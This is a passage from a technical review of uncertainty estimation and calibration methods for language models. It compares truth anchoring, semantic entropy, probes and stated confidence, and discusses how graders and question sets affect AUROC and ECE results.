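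Truth anchoring improved calibration much more than discrimination. A map that keeps the scores in the same order can't change the AUROC, and for Ministral the AUROCs of entropy, perplexity and sequence probability stayed the same on all three sets. Most of the average gain in AUROC came from scores that had ranked answers badly or backwards. For example, a score based on the model's internal states had an AUROC of 0.349 on SciQ before truth anchoring and 0.651 after it, which is what reversing the score would give.

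Semantic entropy was among the scores that gained most, but only because it started low. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.41 and 0.55 for the five models, whereas Kuhn and colleagues reported 0.83 on the same questions with an older model. A gap this large probably reflects differences in how the two teams sampled, grouped or graded answers, so the low figures are weak evidence against semantic entropy in general.

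Truth anchoring can't correct individual confident mistakes. When asked which British novelist had worked for the Post Office and helped introduce the pillar box, the model answered Charles Dickens instead of Anthony Trollope. Truth anchoring lowered the confidence in that answer from 0.877 to 0.591. It raised the confidence in a correct answer to another question, Lord Alan Sugar, from 0.172 to 0.271, which was still well below the confidence in the Dickens answer.

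A fall in ECE also doesn't prove that the network learned anything about truth. Srey and colleagues repeated the training with up to half of the labels corrupted. If they flipped labels at random, the labels with 50% corruption carry no information about which answers are correct. Yet ECE on TriviaQA fell by 0.23 with these labels, more than the 0.17 with clean ones. A network that gives every answer a confidence near the overall accuracy could produce this result. On SciQ, with half the labels corrupted, ECE fell by 0.22, but AUROC also fell by 0.15.

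Using too few labels causes similar problems. With only eight labeled answers, average ECE on TriviaQA still fell by 0.12, but the AUROC also fell, by 0.07. On PopQA, eight labels lowered the average AUROC by 0.51, so the learned map nearly reversed the ranking. It took 128 labels for the AUROC on PopQA to be no worse than without truth anchoring.

The map also depends on the questions used to train it. A network trained on PopQA answers had an average ECE of 0.14 on other PopQA questions, compared with 0.26 for one trained on TriviaQA. Training on SciQ and testing on PopQA lowered the AUROC by 0.06. Labels from the kind of questions the map will be used on are therefore more useful than labels from a convenient benchmark.

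Better discrimination requires more information than one score contains. An earlier method, CUE, gives its correction model the text as well as the score. In a comparison on Ministral, CUE raised the AUROC by 0.07 and truth anchoring raised it by 0.04, but truth anchoring lowered the ECE more (by 0.22, against 0.14 for CUE). Srey and colleagues also got better rankings by combining two scores, especially when one came from the model's internal states and the other from its stated confidence.

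### Confident errors on TruthfulQA

Misconceptions are the obvious place to look for low-entropy errors. *The Confidence Manifold* compared output scores with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers gave each model TruthfulQA questions with true and false reference answers, trained the probes on the truth labels, and tested them on questions not used in training.

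| AUROC on TruthfulQA | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The output scores failed on questions chosen for their popular wrong answers, where token entropy was no better than guessing and semantic entropy was only slightly better. On ordinary science questions, common-sense questions and a set of factual claims, P(True) with Qwen2-7B had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a detector based on activations (0.91 to 0.97).

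The comparison favors the probes because only they were trained on TruthfulQA's labels. They may have learned partly from wording. The researchers found that answer length explained little (AUROC 0.54), but Namjoo and colleagues' classifier reached 0.715 on TruthfulQA's binary version using only surface features such as the number of negations. The probe on the smallest GPT-2 did not score much higher than that classifier.

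The probes also transferred poorly to other question sets. Those trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary sets. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and false responses, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the activations did contain a usable signal, but in a different form from the one learned on TruthfulQA.

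Training the probes on several question sets and testing them on one left out raised the averages on the ordinary sets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five instruction-trained models. The GPT-2 models stayed close to guessing, but they were also smaller and had no instruction training, so the cause isn't clear. The best probe average, 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, was no better than P(True) had achieved on the same three sets without any training. These averages don't measure whether a probe can catch kinds of misconceptions absent from its training data, which is the ability a user would most want.

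The probes also used activations from human-written answers. A model's own free-form answers could produce different activations, and an automatic grader would have to label those answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time to an ordinary question. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models from different families answer 100 TriviaQA questions, then sampled three more answers to each question from each model. One model made nine errors and the other made eight. In six of these 17 errors, all three extra answers agreed with the wrong one, so a detector that scores answers by agreement would have given the wrong answer its highest score.

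Agreement had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for the two models, while the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Gabriel and Wang found the opposite order with small open models. The difference may come from the models, but agreement can also take only four values with three extra samples. There were also so few errors that each error accounts for more than a tenth of the AUROC.

Stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average when Meyer and colleagues asked for it again with an equivalent prompt and the same answers. With a threshold of 0.8 for accepting an answer, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of decisions.

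In longer texts, one false statement can make the next one look certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on claims that a web check did not support, in texts by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Mean entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run. For the largest model, it fell from 0.255 nats on the first claims to 0.167 on the later ones. The later claims were also almost four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

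This may happen because the model conditions later claims on its earlier false statement. If it has wrongly written that a novelist was born in Leeds, it may then assign a high probability to one particular Leeds school. However, the comparison covers only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy also falls on true claims later in a text, the score could still rank true claims against unsupported ones as well as before, although a fixed threshold would miss more errors.

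Chakrabarti argues that this is a problem for any detector that reads only the model's own probabilities. His alternative compares them with those of a stronger model. For each possible next token, he takes the difference δ between the two log-probabilities. Its mean square, weighted by the first model's probabilities, splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

The variance can remain high after the first model's entropy has fallen. When Chakrabarti reduced the variance during writing while keeping the average difference the same, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the text fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This result fits the limiting argument, because the correction relies on information from a second model. Anyone who needs the correction must therefore already have access to a better model.

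### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Developers can train a model to estimate whether its answer will be right, instead of choosing a formula to do so. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi. The models answered multiple-choice questions on general science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. Each model then learned to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option.

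The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data, such as ophthalmology in the medical set, and tested the predictions on those. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The comparison isn't exact, because a probe replaced the verbal statement.)

Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned. They compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with a measure of how concentrated the answers were:

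consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy over the M options. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Consistency is the same in both cases, so a confidence score that tracks it can't distinguish them.

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

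The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions than the medical ones were. To check whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the question sets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions, but consistency on science and medicine questions. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on every question set. For individual questions, confidence also tracked consistency more and accuracy less as the distance from similar training questions grew (correlation 0.49).

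They think the models learned two things. Early in training, the models learned to use consistency, which is available on any question. Later, they learned where they tend to be wrong, but this knowledge applied only to questions like those they had seen. A probe near the middle of the network could still predict consistency but had lost most of its ability to predict accuracy.

These results help explain why the TruthfulQA probes performed so well on TruthfulQA and so poorly elsewhere. In both experiments, truth labels helped detect confident errors that resembled the labeled ones, but neither experiment shows that a model has a general internal signal for its own confident mistakes. Still, a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is useful, and consistency was the part that transferred. The tests covered only fairly small models in a compressed format, so larger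 models or models that reason before answering might learn something more general.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Instruction training and the chat format can make a model overconfident in its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their wrong ones. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer appeared to come from the user, but as high as 0.6 when it appeared to be the model's own.

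The models rejected these answers in one setting and partly accepted them in another, so they had not simply lost the information. Changing the format recovered some of the information hidden in the chat format. A misconception would be different, because we would expect a model to accept it from either speaker.

Base models are often better calibrated than the models trained from them, so another approach uses the base model's signals to correct the trained model's confidence. Li and colleagues included one such method, BaseCal, in their tests on long mathematical reasoning. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of problems.

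| Average ECE | Length-normalized likelihood | BaseCal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, three models | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3, two models | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3, two models | 0.41 | 0.35 |

BaseCal helped only with the Gemma models, and even there the error remained large. All these values are high partly because the tests used about as many wrong answers as correct ones. The result is less surprising given that Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are reliably calibrated on short answers but not when they reason step by step. The base model may therefore have been too poorly calibrated to help much. Short factual answers would be a fairer test of the idea.

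### Comparing whole models by their entropy

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* found that models with lower average entropy tended to be more truthful on TruthfulQA, but controlling for model size made the correlation much weaker.

Even the stronger correlation is hard to read as a sign of truthfulness because of how they measured entropy. They gave eight models 100 general instructions rather than TruthfulQA questions, cut each text off at various lengths between 20 and 150 tokens, and averaged the entropy of the next token over the texts at each length. A model's score was the lowest of these averages. It reflects how confidently the model predicts ordinary text, which larger models are generally better at predicting. The score had a correlation of −0.85 with the logarithm of model size.

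The measure was also sensitive to the choice of text lengths. Its correlation with performance on another task, resolving ambiguous sentences, was −0.44 with texts of up to 100 tokens, −0.60 with up to 200 and −0.87 with up to 500. With eight models, an ordinary correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the choice of lengths alone could determine whether the result looked convincing.

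### How graders can change the result

All these tests need a way to decide which answers are correct. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers need a grader, and different graders give different results. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared two common types. Older graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while newer ones use a language model to judge whether the two match. The two types often differed on which answers were correct, and on two of the question sets they also led to different rankings of the uncertainty scores.

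Random grading mistakes lower the AUROC of every score. If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, and there are equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of labels wrong, the measured AUROC is 0.74. The drop is larger when the model makes few errors. If 90% of its answers are correct, half of those labeled incorrect will actually be correct, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65. Labeling errors alone can therefore make a detector look worse on a more accurate model.

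Systematic grading mistakes are more harmful because they can favor one score over another. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of the six words matches, which gives an F-score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.29. A grader with a threshold of 0.3 would mark the answer wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for longer answers, so this shared bias against length would give it credit for detecting an error in a correct answer.

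Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers in these question sets are only one or two words long, which makes such mistakes likely. They measured how often each score ranked among the top three, first using an average over several language-model judges and then using whichever grader suited that score best.

| Share of tests in which the score ranked in the top three | Average of judges | Most favorable grader |
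|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |
| Log-probability of the single most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |

Minimum token probability could rank among the best scores or the weaker ones, depending on the grader. Answer length, which uses no probabilities, ranked in the top three in more than half of the tests with a favorable grader. It still ranked there in almost a third of the tests with the average of judges, so length must also be related to correctness itself, as it was in Gabriel and Wang's tests.

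Some of the best-known AUROCs for semantic entropy and token-level scores are not directly comparable, even on the same question sets. Kuhn and colleagues and Duan and colleagues graded answers by word overlap, while Farquhar and colleagues used a language model.

### How the choice of questions can change the result

A score that works on one set of questions can fail on another, and which sets it works on varies between models. Srey and colleagues measured these AUROCs before applying truth anchoring.

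| Model and score | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, entropy | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3-4B, P(True) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B, entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, P(True) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3-8B, entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Ministral-3-8B, P(True) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The TriviaQA and SciQ results support using entropy with any of the three models, but on PopQA, Qwen's entropy was lower for wrong answers than for correct ones more often than not, while P(True) worked well. PopQA's questions are about less famous people and things, and a small model may fall back on one familiar answer when it doesn't know the right one. That would produce a false answer with low entropy, but this evidently didn't happen with Ministral. Results from one model are therefore a poor basis for choosing a score for another.

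### Making the tests more reliable

For questions that need a language-model judge, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges with different instructions, calculating the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a score's measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it.

Many published differences are smaller than that. For example, first-token confidence beat agreement in meaning by 0.027 in Gabriel and Wang's tests, which used a single judge. Some of a judge's errors cancel when two scores are tested on the same answers, so the difference is more reliable than either value. Still, adding a second judge from another model family would be an easy check. Averaging across judges can't remove mistakes they all make, such as accepting a common misconception when the reference answer is vague.

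Tasks with an exact test of correctness avoid the problem. Software can run a program against its tests and check the answers to many math problems. Bouchard and colleagues' results on code are more trustworthy in this respect than most results on trivia, though a method that works well on code may not work well on facts.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest checking that uncertainty doesn't fall when a question comes from an unfamiliar source or has been deliberately garbled. These tests need no correctness labels, but a score could pass them and still miss every confident misconception. To summarize many tests, the researchers propose an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, in which each score gains or loses points according to which other scores it beats. This makes it harder to promote a score by reporting only the models, questions and graders on which it did best.
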